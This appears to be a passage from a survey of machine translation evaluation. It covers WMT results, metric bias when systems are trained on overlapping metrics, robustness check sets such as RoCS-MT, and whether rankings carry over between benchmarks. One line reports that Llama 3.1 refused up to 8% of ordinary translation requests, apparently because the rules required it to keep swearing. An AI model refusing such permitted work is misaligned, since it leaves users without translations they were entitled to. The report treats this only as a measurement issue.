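| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Its developers had used reinforcement learning with two reward signals. One was XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the automatic ranking. The other was GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, while the ranking used GEMBA with two other models. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain the discrepancy, and they observed similar falls for other systems that used metrics in training or to select candidates. Before the human results were published, the organisers had warned of bias towards systems that select candidates with metrics, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation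 Systems* (2025).

Tuning probably doesn't explain everything. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, an error that quality estimation metrics are likely to miss because they usually have no information about the intended language. For Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, which was not one of the reward signals. The model still ranked first on that metric and sixth with the raters. The raters also put it in the top group for 10 language pairs among openly released models of up to 20 billion parameters.

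To estimate the effect of tuning more generally, Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison of metrics using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET's system-level agreement with raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed (0.789 to 0.786). Most of COMET's disadvantage in ranking systems that year was therefore due to the systems being evaluated rather than the length or difficulty of the text. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

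### Separating the metric's error from the system's

A company can find out how much of a drop in score comes from the metric by having people rate a sample of each kind of text. Suppose it scores two systems on news and on its own engineering reports. For simplicity, assume that the metric and the raters use the same scale and agree exactly on news. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | News, metric | News, raters | Reports, metric | Reports, raters |
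|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88 | 88 | 76 | 84 |
| System B | 86 | 86 | 78 | 81 |

System A's metric score drops 12 points on the reports, but the raters find a drop of 4, so the other 8 points are metric error. System B's score drops 8 points and the raters find a drop of 5, so its metric error is 3 points. Because these errors differ, B scores higher on the metric for the reports, while the raters prefer A.

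Metric errors can also hide a loss in quality, for example when the metric does not penalize missing sentences. The raters therefore need the complete source and translation. Otherwise, they may agree with the metric only because they miss the same errors.

Human scores also vary. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators who rated the same translations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where many translations were unusable. Having the same people rate both kinds of text, with at least two rating each passage, keeps differences between raters from being mistaken for differences between domains. With few passages or little agreement, a gap of 3 points between the metric and the raters could easily be due to chance.

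## How robustness check sets are built and read

A robustness check set, also called a challenge set or test suite, is a test set that researchers choose or alter to probe a known weakness, such as poor handling of misspellings. They report the results beside those from the main benchmark. These sets can help identify which feature of a text causes errors, whereas human ratings can only measure how well a system translates, for example, a company's reports.

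The texts in a check set are deliberately untypical, and the useful result is usually a comparison between two versions of the same text or a failure rate on one type of item. An ordinary benchmark samples typical text, so its average estimates quality on text of that kind. Developers use a training set to fit a model's parameters and a tuning set to choose between versions of the model.

WMT (2026) accepts test suites from outside researchers, who supply source texts and an evaluation method, which may be manual. The organisers add these texts to the main test data and send the researchers the translations from all participating systems. The organisers explain that serious errors can become "hidden in the average" when the surrounding output is good.

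### Four designs

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text with artificial errors | how fast quality falls as one kind of damage increases | whether real errors have the same effect |
| Real noisy text with a normalised twin | how much non-standard writing costs in real posts | which departure from the standard did the harm, unless someone labels them |
| Hand-written items for one phenomenon | whether a system can handle that phenomenon | how often the phenomenon occurs in use |
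| Hard texts selected by a difficulty model | differences between strong systems | average quality, or why a text is hard |

Artificial errors take little work to produce, since a program can add them to any existing test set and the reference translations still apply. Pairing real noisy text with a version that an editor has normalised takes much more work and depends on the editor's judgement, but the noisy text contains the errors and slang that people really produce.

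Hand-written items, such as the 54 English sentences that Shejole and colleagues assembled to test missing punctuation, are often simple to score because each has one thing to get right. ContraPro tests pronouns in a similar way, with items drawn from subtitles. Hand-written sets tend to be small. If a system fails 20% of 54 items, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. They also cover only the problems their writers thought of.

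### Robustness and consistency ratios

A low score on noisy text may mean that noise harms a system, or that the system is weak on any text. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, separate the two with a ratio:

robustness = quality on the altered text / quality on the original text

Quality can be any score against a reference, such as BLEU. In their example, one system falls from 40 to 38 BLEU when the input contains errors, and another stays at 37. Dividing each system's score on noisy input by its score on clean input gives a robustness of 0.95 for the first and 1 for the second. The first is still the better choice for noisy text because it scores 1 BLEU higher there, so the ratio is only useful alongside the scores.

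A second measure needs no reference translation:

consistency = similarity between the two translations

Niu and colleagues measure the consistency of two translations by calculating BLEU twice, using each translation once as the reference for the other, and taking the harmonic mean. High consistency implies robustness, but a system can be robust without it because a sentence can have many good translations. In their experiments, consistency and robustness correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair.

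They used both to test subword regularization, which varies how training words are split. BPE-Dropout and SentencePiece are two versions of it. For the English–German results below, a program misspelt about one word in ten.

| Word splitting | Clean BLEU | Misspelt BLEU | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary byte pair encoding | 39.7 | 29.4 | 74% | 61% |
| SentencePiece | 39.9 | 31.9 | 80% | 66% |
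| BPE-Dropout | 39.7 | 33.1 | 84% | 71% |

The three are practically equal on clean text, but the ratio clearly separates them on misspelt text. The advantage disappeared on real English–French Reddit comments from MTNT, where ordinary encoding scored 34.2 BLEU and BPE-Dropout 33.4, a difference within the margin of error. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained the common natural misspellings. A check set with only artificial errors would have suggested a benefit that users of such forums would not have noticed.

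### Texts that a model predicts to be hard

Strong systems now make so few errors on ordinary test texts that the scores hardly separate them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that in WMT's 2024 evaluation, the best system for each language pair nearly always received between 90 and 100 points. It tests several ways of finding harder texts automatically, including Sentinel-src, a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict translation quality from the source text alone.

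To compare the methods, the researchers calculated Kendall's τ between the predicted difficulty of the source texts and the human scores for each system's translations. They then averaged the results over systems and languages.

| Prediction based on | Agreement (τ) |
|---|---|
| the human scores themselves, averaged over systems and languages | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src, 2024 version | 0.182 |
| trial translations by four models, scored by a metric | 0.177 |
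| length of the text | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o's opinion of the difficulty | 0.080 |
| random numbers | 0.003 |

Even the averaged human scores reach only 0.224, because a text that is hard for one system or target language may be easy for another. Sentinel-src comes fairly close to that figure, and GPT-4o does worse than counting words.

Sentinel-src rated the sentence "City get a nice easy draw at home" as very hard. It is short and correctly spelt, but a translator has to know that City is a football club and that a draw can be the selection of an opponent. Sentinel-src also tends strongly to rate longer texts as harder, so a set selected with it may partly test length. Builders can limit this by choosing the hardest texts within each length band.

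Trial translations create a different bias. If a builder keeps the texts that four models translated badly, the set will be unfairly hard for those four. It will also include texts that the models translated well but the metric scored too low. Sentinel-src avoids trial translations, but its predictions agreed less well with the human scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro than for other systems, so a set built with it might be somewhat easier for that model.

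A language model can also write hard texts from scratch. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes a text, a translation system translates it and a metric scores the result. The model then receives the translation and score, with an instruction to make the text harder while changing at most 75% of the best attempt so far. This can produce any number of items, but nobody wrote them to communicate something, and the loop may find weaknesses in the metric rather than in the translation system.

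### Unknown domains at WMT in 2020

Developers who know what a check set contains can prepare for it. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a task that dealt with this by running in two phases. In the zero-shot phase, eleven teams received source texts without any information about where they came from, which tested how well their systems coped with unfamiliar text. In the few-shot phase, the organisers released about 10,000 translated sentence pairs from one of the test domains, and teams could adapt their systems and submit again. This tested how much a little relevant data helped and whether adapting to one domain harmed the others.

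The text came from comments by Wikipedia editors, Reddit posts, and German sentences from Common Voice, a collection of recordings with transcripts. To make the Wikipedia set especially hard, the organisers translated about 17,000 comments with their own system and looked for warning signs, such as a toxic word that appeared only in the translation, a missing name, a reversal of sentiment or an idiom in the source. They then drew equally from the comments showing each sign. Specia and colleagues acknowledge that using a single system biases the selection towards that system's weaknesses and recommend using several.

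Professional translators rated 400 translations per system on each set and marked catastrophic errors, those that critically change the message, for example by reversing a negation or introducing abuse.

| Test set | Systems' translations with a catastrophic error | Human references with one |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, selected for difficulty | 49–76% | 23% |
| Reddit posts | 36–51% | 16–18% |
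| Common Voice sentences | 6–15% | 4% |

The references serve as a control. If raters find a catastrophic error in 23% of professional translations, some of the errors they find in machine output are probably not real either. Specia and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes penalised a faithful translation of an abusive comment for being abusive.

Only one team, Naver Labs, entered the few-shot phase. After training on Reddit examples, its English–Japanese system made catastrophic errors in 36% of its translations of Reddit posts, down from 49%. The training also helped with Wikipedia comments, another kind of informal writing, where the rate fell from 59% to 51% even though the system had received no examples from that domain.

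### RoCS-MT: the same posts in three forms

RoCS-MT pairs real posts with normalised versions. To build it, Rachel Bawden and Benoît Sagot searched Reddit for English posts with a lot of non-standard writing, selected passages and split them into sentences by hand. Splitting required judgement, because many posts had no full stops and some had line breaks in the middle of a sentence. They then rewrote the sentences in standard English as far as they could without making them unnatural. For instance, they kept "lol", since few people would write "laughing out loud". Professional translators worked from the normalised text.

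In *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, Bawden and Sagot (2025) present the second version, which restores some dialect grammar that the first had wrongly corrected and adds alternative references for cases where a person's gender is unclear. It also labels each change between the original and normalised text, using more than 40 categories. These distinguish accidental misspellings ("furhter") from dropped vowels ("ppl"), digits used for their sound ("m8") and self-censorship ("upv*te").

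At WMT in 2025, 56 submissions translated the posts from English into one or more of 12 languages. Each system received whole posts in three forms: normalised, original with one sentence per line, and original with only the writer's line breaks. Several target languages had no references, so Bawden and Sagot scored the output with two quality estimation metrics, COMETKiwi (higher is better) and MetricX (lower is better). The table shows some of the English–Czech results.

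| System | Metric | Normalised | Original, split by hand | Original, writer's line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | COMETKiwi | 79.8 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| | MetricX | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | COMETKiwi | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| | MetricX | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| NLLB | COMETKiwi | 77.2 | 68.9 | 63.6 |
| | MetricX | 7.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | COMETKiwi | 76.3 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
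| | MetricX | 8.2 | 13.6 | 14.2 |

CUNI-DocTransformer was 3.5 COMETKiwi points behind GPT-4.1 on normalised posts and nearly 15 points behind on the originals. Both language models lost less than NLLB on both metrics, but the size of the difference depends on the metric. By COMETKiwi, NLLB lost 8.3 points and GPT-4.1 lost 6.6. By MetricX, NLLB's loss was more than twice GPT-4.1's.

These drops reflect more than translation quality. In some rows of the published tables, several systems have identical scores, apparently because their translations were missing. In Icelandic and Maasai, for example, Yolu, Algharb and Wenyiil all score 35.9 on the normalised posts and 22.7 on the originals. If there was no translation in either case, the 13-point drop must come from the source text's effect on the metric. Peters and Martins avoided this problem by giving their metric the standardised post when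 scoring both translations.

The same rows weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Bawden and Sagot interpret very large COMETKiwi drops in Icelandic and Maasai as a sign that systems struggle more with non-standard text when the target language has little training data. But GPT-4.1, whose scores look normal, lost less in Icelandic (5.7 points) and Maasai (2.4) than in Czech (6.6).

COMETKiwi also scores these apparently missing translations well above zero. A robustness ratio calculated from those scores would understate losses, so it is safer to use the difference in points.

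Line breaks mattered much less than noise for most systems. Removing the hand-made sentence breaks changed GPT-4.1's COMETKiwi score by no more than 0.3 points in any of the 12 languages. Unlike normalising a post, moving the line breaks leaves the words and their order intact. The systems also received the whole post either way, so they had the same context and could infer the sentence boundaries. A system that translates each line separately would be more sensitive, because a line without punctuation may contain several sentences. NLLB, which was trained on single sentences, lost a further 5.3 points in Czech.

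### What a correct translation of "moooorrreeee" is

One RoCS-MT post reads "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte we neeeeed a return to The Discouuurrrse". The Czech translations differ in whether they translate the stretched words and whether they stretch the Czech words too. The scores below are for the whole document.

| System | Czech output | COMETKiwi (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
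|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | all in Czech, with stretched words | 49.6 | 14.6 |
| GemTrans | all in Czech, in standard spelling | 54.7 | 4.6 |
| NLLB | stretched English words left in place | 68.0 | 15.3 |

COMETKiwi gives its highest score to NLLB's output, which a Czech reader without English could not understand. MetricX gives its best score to GemTrans's output, a normal Czech sentence. Both metrics score GPT-4.1's translation poorly, although Bawden and Sagot consider it good because it keeps the meaning and the emphasis.

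The metrics are clearly unreliable here, but better metrics would not settle whether GPT-4.1 or GemTrans is right. RoCS-MT's own references would favour GemTrans, because the translators worked from normalised text without stretched words. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, show that other data sets would favour GPT-4.1. They compared the instructions behind four sets of translated posts and identified 12 non-standard phenomena. Translators could normalise a phenomenon, copy it unchanged, or transfer it, which means using an equivalent in the target language. (Machine translation systems also omit things and tone down swearing, which none of the instructions asked for.)

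| | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | normalise | normalise | normalise | normalise |
| Stretched words | normalise | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| Abbreviations such as "gonna" | normalise | normalise | normalise | transfer |
| Acronyms such as "TBH" | normalise, if natural | normalise, if natural | transfer | transfer |
| Repeated or missing punctuation | normalise | copy | copy | copy |

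Instructions to translators vary with the purpose of the test set. FooTweets, a set of football tweets, was built to study sentiment, so its translations keep signs of excitement. RoCS-MT was designed to have consistent, high-quality references, and translators differ in how they transfer slang. Only 5 of the 12 rules are the same in RoCS-MT and PFSMB, a set of French social media posts.

To measure how much this affects scores, Nishimwe and colleagues added each data set's rules to the prompts of three language models. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, followed them best, and its COMET score on MMTC rose by up to about 9 points, mostly because it stopped leaving out the usernames at the start of tweets. On RoCS-MT, the set's own rules added only 0.2 points, which suggests that the model already normalises by default. The rules from the other three sets lowered its score. A model can therefore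 lose points for following a reasonable policy that the check set's builders did not choose.

The results for the other two models were less informative. Tower mostly did not follow the rules, and Llama 3.1 refused up to 8% of requests, probably because the rules required it to preserve swearing.

If style does not matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using either a metric without references or several references that range from standard to informal. If a particular style matters, they recommend putting its rules in the prompt and evaluating against references that follow them, ideally with a language model judge given the same rules. Using a metric without references is a weaker option than using several references, since COMETKiwi, a reference-free metric, gave NLLB higher scores for leaving words in English. Nishimwe and colleagues also found that COMETKiwi performs poorly on very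 non-standard output.

Since 2026, WMT has let test suite creators attach their own prompt to every item. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the main task would also include instructions on how to translate the texts. With such a prompt, a check set can ask for stretched Czech words or for standard spelling, and GPT-4.1's translation can be judged against that request. The result then also depends on how well a system follows instructions, which puts systems that cannot take them, such as NLLB, at a disadvantage.

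### Running a check

The tester should settle the texts, the rules for a correct translation and the scoring method before anyone tunes the system. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to drop items as unfair after seeing that a favoured system failed them. A separate tuning set can contain the same kinds of errors as the check set, but it should not share any posts with it.

Each system should translate both versions of every text, with the same prompt and settings. Pairing removes much of the chance variation from the comparison, because a post that is hard in its original form is usually also hard when normalised. For example, Niu and colleagues found that ordinary byte pair encoding had a robustness ratio of 74%, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The standard deviation would have been about 2 points if the clean and misspelt scores had come from unrelated sentences.

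A paired bootstrap estimates whether a difference between two systems could be due to chance. Suppose a check set has 200 posts, and that normalising them raises system A's average score by 4 points and system B's by 7. (The numbers are invented.) The tester proceeds as follows:

1. For each post, subtract A's gain from B's gain. The average of these differences is 3 points.
2. Draw 200 posts at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Calculate the average difference for this sample.
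3. Repeat the draw 1,000 times or more and sort the averages.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% interval.

If the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9, noise probably harms B more on posts of this kind. If it runs from −0.6 to 6.6, the set is too small to tell. The tester should draw whole posts instead of sentences, because sentences by the same writer tend to share habits and problems. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the tester must recalculate it over the whole of each new sample.

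The report should include the worst results as well as the average. If the text is labelled, the tester can separately score posts with a particular feature, such as dropped vowels or missing words. The tester should interpret scores for small groups cautiously. If a tester checks 40 labels at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look significant by chance, so a surprising weakness is worth retesting on new posts.

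Someone also has to read the output. Reading the RoCS-MT translations for a few minutes would reveal English words in the Czech and any missing files, neither of which is obvious from an average score. The most useful translations to read are those with the largest drops in score, those on which two metrics disagree, and a random sample of the rest.

A check set loses its value as a test once developers train on it. In *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) warned that GPT-4, the best system on the first version of their set, might have seen the source posts in training because the posts came from a public website. WMT publishes the source texts of every test suite, so later models may train on those too. Builders can keep part of a set private and regularly replace the public part. A retired set is still useful for tuning, or for confirming that a new version of a system hasn't reintroduced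 an old error.

### Hard cases and average use

The failure rate on a check set is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because the people who build check sets look for failures. For example, the catastrophic error rates of 49% to 76% on Wikipedia comments in 2020 do not apply to Wikipedia comments in general, because the organisers had selected the comments by looking for signs of bad translation.

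A check set can still contribute to an estimate of average quality if its items are a fair sample of one type of text. The company then needs to know how common that type is:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of each type in use × failure rate on that type)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that system A fails on 2% of plainly written messages and 30% of messages full of slang, while system B fails on 3% and 10%. If a tenth of a company's messages are full of slang, A fails on 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% of all messages and B on 3.7%. If only one message in fifty is full of slang, the rates are about 2.6% and 3.1%, and A is the better choice. A would score better on an ordinary benchmark of plain text in both cases.

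This calculation does not work for texts selected by a difficulty model, because nobody knows what share of a company's messages is as hard as those texts. Such a set is mainly useful for comparing strong systems and finding errors to fix.

Some errors are also too serious to measure with an average. Suppose that 5% of the sentences in medicine leaflets are warnings with a negation, and that a system reverses the meaning of 2% of these warnings. In a random sample of 1,000 leaflet sentences, the system would make one such dangerous error on average and often none, whereas it would make about 20 in a check set of 1,000 negated warnings.

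## Whether scores and rankings carry over from one test to another

A check set can rule out a system that reverses warnings in medicine leaflets. To choose among the remaining systems, most companies assume that the best system on a published benchmark will also be the best on their own texts. If every system's score falls equally on those texts, this affects only how far the companies can trust the translations, but if the ranking changes, they may buy the wrong system.

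Scores can fall sharply from one test to another while the ranking of systems barely changes. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 22 systems on FLORES-200 and on a new set of specialist Chinese and English texts. From Chinese to English, the systems' average score on XCOMET-XXL, a large trained metric, was 96.2 on FLORES-200 and 63.5 on the new set, but their order was much the same on both. A buyer could have chosen a system from the FLORES-200 ranking with little loss, but would have been misled by taking 63.5 as a measure of quality, because XCOMET gives low scores to unfamiliar kinds of text. On GEMBA, here a language-model judge that gives a single score from 0 to 100, the average fell by only about 6 points, from 92.7 to 86.8.

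### Twenty-two systems on specialist Chinese

HardMTBench has 10,000 sentence pairs in 12 domains, and systems translate each pair in both directions. To select them, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate about 80,000 candidates for the domain knowledge they require (D) and their difficulty (F), and list the technical terms, from which they calculated term density (T). They then kept the candidates in each domain with the highest hardness:

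H = 0.4 D + 0.4 F + 0.2 T

The harder texts separate the systems better. In Chinese-to-English translation, the best and worst systems were 7.9 GEMBA points apart on FLORES-200 and 15.7 on HardMTBench.

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. With GEMBA scores averaged over both directions, the squared differences for the 22 systems add up to 210.5, so

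ρ = 1 − (6 × 210.5) / (22 × 483) = 0.88

The correlation across all 22 systems is high, but it depends heavily on the weaker systems, which did badly on both tests. Among the 11 systems that scored best on FLORES-200, the coefficient is only about 0.62, compared with 0.90 among the other 11. Most buyers choose from the top half, where the FLORES-200 averages all lie within about one point, so small differences can change the order.

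Some models' rankings change a lot between tests. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, came third on FLORES-200 from English to Chinese but twelfth on HardMTBench. Over both directions, a reasoning version of Qwen3.5 rose from fourteenth on FLORES-200 to fifth on HardMTBench.

In English-to-Chinese translation, Microsoft Translator only fell from twentieth to last, but its gap to the best system grew from 3.7 points to 14.4. A company might accept a 3.7-point gap for a lower price. The coefficient doesn't account for the size of these gaps.

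The choice of metric also affects the order. Hy-MT2-30B, a specialised translation model, came first on HardMTBench in both directions according to XCOMET but only eleventh on average according to GEMBA. (Tencent developed both the model and the benchmark.)

Domains that sound technical can be easier to translate than others. Averaged over all the systems, the GEMBA scores were between 90.6 and 92.0 for finance, law and healthcare, 82.8 for film and television text, and 75.7 for history. But in finance and law the systems used the listed translation of a technical term less than 59% of the time, though some of the alternatives were probably acceptable.

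### Human ratings by domain at WMT25

Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems at WMT in 2025. Participants entered 36 of them, and the other 24 were language models and online services whose translations the organisers collected. Professional annotators rated the translations in about half of the 30 language pairs. Segments averaged about 100 words, and each domain contributed roughly 9,000 words of source text so that no single domain would dominate the average.

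Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 language pairs. But even the best system's quality varied greatly by domain. From English to Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 out of 100 on literary text and 71.0 on speech. From English to Russian, the scores were 94.8 and 77.0. An overall average in the eighties would not show how well the system translated either kind of text.

Fiction's advantage in 2025 may come largely from the way the organisers selected texts, and it does not show that fiction is easy to translate. The organisers selected difficult texts for news, speech and social media but had too little literary material to do the same for fiction. They discarded 90% of the speech clips at this stage and then removed others by hand. The English literary text was two chapters of one amateur story, so its score reflects a single writer's style. In 2024, speech was also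 the hardest domain, but literary text was about as difficult as news and social media (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

Speech was harder partly because its source text contained recognition errors. Participants received an automatic transcript along with the recording, and many systems could use only the transcript. For translation from Czech, the human translators corrected the transcript against the video before translating. A text-only system could therefore translate the faulty transcript accurately and still produce output that differed from the reference.

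### The same systems on Reddit posts

The systems at WMT25 also translated the Reddit posts of RoCS-MT, so their ranks on the main test can be compared with their ranks on noisy text. From English to Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the human evaluation of the main test and thirteenth on RoCS-MT. Laniqo, a participant's system, ranked sixteenth in the human evaluation and third on RoCS-MT. Across the 17 systems with both ranks, the two rankings are practically unrelated.

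The systems ranked differently on the Reddit posts than on the main test set, but the scoring method had changed along with the text. Human raters scored the main test set, while two quality estimation metrics, COMETKiwi and MetricX, scored the Reddit posts. Either change could have reordered the systems, so the new order doesn't by itself show that the human ranking is useless for noisy text.

Bawden and Sagot advise caution. They note that success on edited text may not carry over to non-standard text, but also that the metrics may be inaccurate on such text and that some systems used quality estimation in their development. They mark seven systems, including Laniqo, whose developers declared using it. The list is incomplete, since it omits Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came second overall on RoCS-MT and was trained with metric scores as rewards.

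COMETKiwi and MetricX often produce different rankings from the same translations. Across all the languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 38th on COMETKiwi and 7th on MetricX. Among the 33 systems that translated into all 12 languages, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.30. Leaving out three systems that tie for 52nd on COMETKiwi but rank 9th to 11th on MetricX raises the correlation to 0.54.

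Part of the disagreement comes from how Bawden and Sagot combine results across languages. They count how often each system finishes in the top tenth for a language and use lower placings only to break ties. The three systems each had one top-tenth finish on MetricX and none on COMETKiwi. DeepSeek-V3 came 23rd on MetricX, with no finishes in the top tenth, one in the second and seven in the third. Such a ranking is a poor guide for a company that needs consistently good translation in many languages.

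To find out whether noise changes the systems' ranking, the same people would have to rate every system on both the Reddit posts and their normalised versions.

Systems with strong main results at WMT25 also showed weaknesses on the other test suites. Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems still had trouble with specialist terminology, complex sentences and grammatical gender in some language pairs, although language models had improved in certain specialised domains.

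### One set of ratings, two rankings at WMT26

In 2026 WMT changed its human evaluation. Annotators would rate every submitted system, with fewer ratings for weaker ones, and would count a failure to follow instructions as an error. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the released ratings, which cover 48 systems and about 102,000 items. The strongest general-purpose models include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

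Their own entry, PseudoRef, was an attempt to produce reference translations automatically. For each document, it collected translations from seven models and chose one mainly by its MetricX score. Its human scores varied widely by domain:

| Domain | Documents | Segments | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 72 | 1,825 | 86.8 |
| Fact-checking | 6 | 32 | 85.2 |
| News | 179 | 2,130 | 82.6 |
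| Education | 10 | 33 | 81.8 |
| Social media | 509 | 2,130 | 68.5 |
| Speech | 1,516 | 1,516 | 63.2 |

PseudoRef's overall rank depends on how the scores are averaged. Among the 44 systems in the language pairs it entered, it comes thirteenth with a score of 75.8 if every segment counts equally, but twentieth with 67.4 if every document does. Annotators rated each speech recording as a single segment, whereas a software document could have up to 37. Speech, PseudoRef's weakest domain, therefore makes up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Machine translations that people had corrected rise from eighth place to second when documents are weighted equally instead of segments.

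Both averages are valid, and the released data does not show which one the official ranking uses. The software scores matter most to a company that translates mainly software, and the speech scores matter most to a broadcaster. When Kanojia and colleagues repeatedly resampled the segments, PseudoRef's rank by segment lay between eleventh and fifteenth in 95% of the samples, so a difference of one or two places could easily be due to chance.

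PseudoRef's speech score also reflects which models' translations it kept. On recordings where it had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 80.1, about the same as the six strong entries used for comparison. It scored only 52.5 where it had kept one from an open model, usually a specialised translation model, which was roughly 24 points below those entries on the same recordings.

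PseudoRef used these weaker translations because Kanojia and colleagues relied on MetricX, which agreed best with people about the order of systems when they tested three metrics on the WMT25 ratings. That agreement did not carry over to the 2026 texts, where MetricX gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters gave an average of 54.1 to the documents for which PseudoRef used TranslateGemma, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini. These averages come from different documents, but comparisons on identical segments lead to the same conclusion.

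Strong systems also have difficulty with speech and social media. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents that came with a video or screenshot. Annotators judged translations of the second group against the original video or screenshot, so transcript errors could lower the score.

Rankings of human translations vary too. At WMT25, the human reference was in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the 2026 ratings, translations that people had written from scratch came first under both ways of averaging. However, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic evaluator that gives these translations an average rank of only 13.3 within each language pair, compared with 1.3 for corrected machine output. The human and automatic rankings don't cover exactly the same language pairs, but the difference suggests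 that the evaluator ranks translations made without a machine too low.

Tests have become harder, so scores from different years are not comparable. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports human ratings of one system on texts from both 2024 and 2026. The older test was nearly solved for widely used languages, while the newer one was much harder, with software as its easiest domain. A lower score in 2026 than in 2024 therefore does not indicate that translation has become worse.

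The 2026 test suites in the programme published by Machine Translate include ones on Korean games, German legal terminology and models that refuse to translate. The findings paper for that year's separate terminology task is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". So a system may do well with a glossary that someone else has prepared and still do badly when it has to find the terms itself.

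### How the current models compare

Newer models have replaced the best general-purpose systems in all of these comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, tested in 2025, are several generations old, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 now have successors. *Hy-MT3* compares more recent models on several tests, but it mostly uses language models instead of people as judges.

The table below ranks seven leading models, all of which reason before they translate. The FLORES-200 ranks cover translation between English and 31 other languages, excluding Chinese. TransRubric, Tencent's own method, averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen3.5 model. GEMBA uses an open OpenAI model as its judge.

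| Model | FLORES-200, TransRubric | WMT26, TransRubric | FLORES-200, GEMBA | WMT26, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With TransRubric, the squared rank differences between the two tests add up to 16:

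ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (7 × 48) = 0.71

With GEMBA they add up to 56, which gives a coefficient of exactly 0. Both judges scored the same translations, but the FLORES-200 order largely carries over to WMT26 only with the other judge's scores.

With only seven systems, either coefficient could be far off by chance. The FLORES-200 ranking could also change easily, because the seven systems' GEMBA scores span only 1.4 points, compared with 7.5 on WMT26.

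The higher coefficient may partly reflect a bias that both TransRubric rankings share. TransRubric ranks a DeepSeek model first and a Qwen model second on both tests, and its two judges come from the same two model families. If judges favour the style of their own family, the order will look stable for a reason unrelated to translation quality. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since GEMBA also puts these two models at the top on WMT26.

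A test can also stop separating strong systems. In May 2026, HardMTBench distinguished the leading models better than FLORES-200 did. By November, the seven models above had GEMBA scores within 1.6 points of one another on HardMTBench.

### Law, sport and following instructions

*Hy-MT3* also reports results on 5,000 samples of text from real use, divided equally among ten domains and scored by TransRubric without reference translations. The top seven models rank in the same order on law as on sport. This is partly due to chance, because the models in fourth to sixth place on law are only 0.12 points apart. Still, by this method, the subject of the text matters little when choosing among these models.

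It matters more among models that a company might run on its own machines:

| Model | Law | Sport | Finance | All ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-7B | 91.7 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 87.9 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 84.8 |

The small specialised model beats the general-purpose model by nearly 4 points on legal text. The general-purpose model is slightly ahead on sport, although it is more than 4 points behind overall. *Hy-MT3* attributes larger models' advantage on HardMTBench to their capacity to store more knowledge of the world. This may also explain the sport result, since sports reports often depend on knowing players, teams and competitions.

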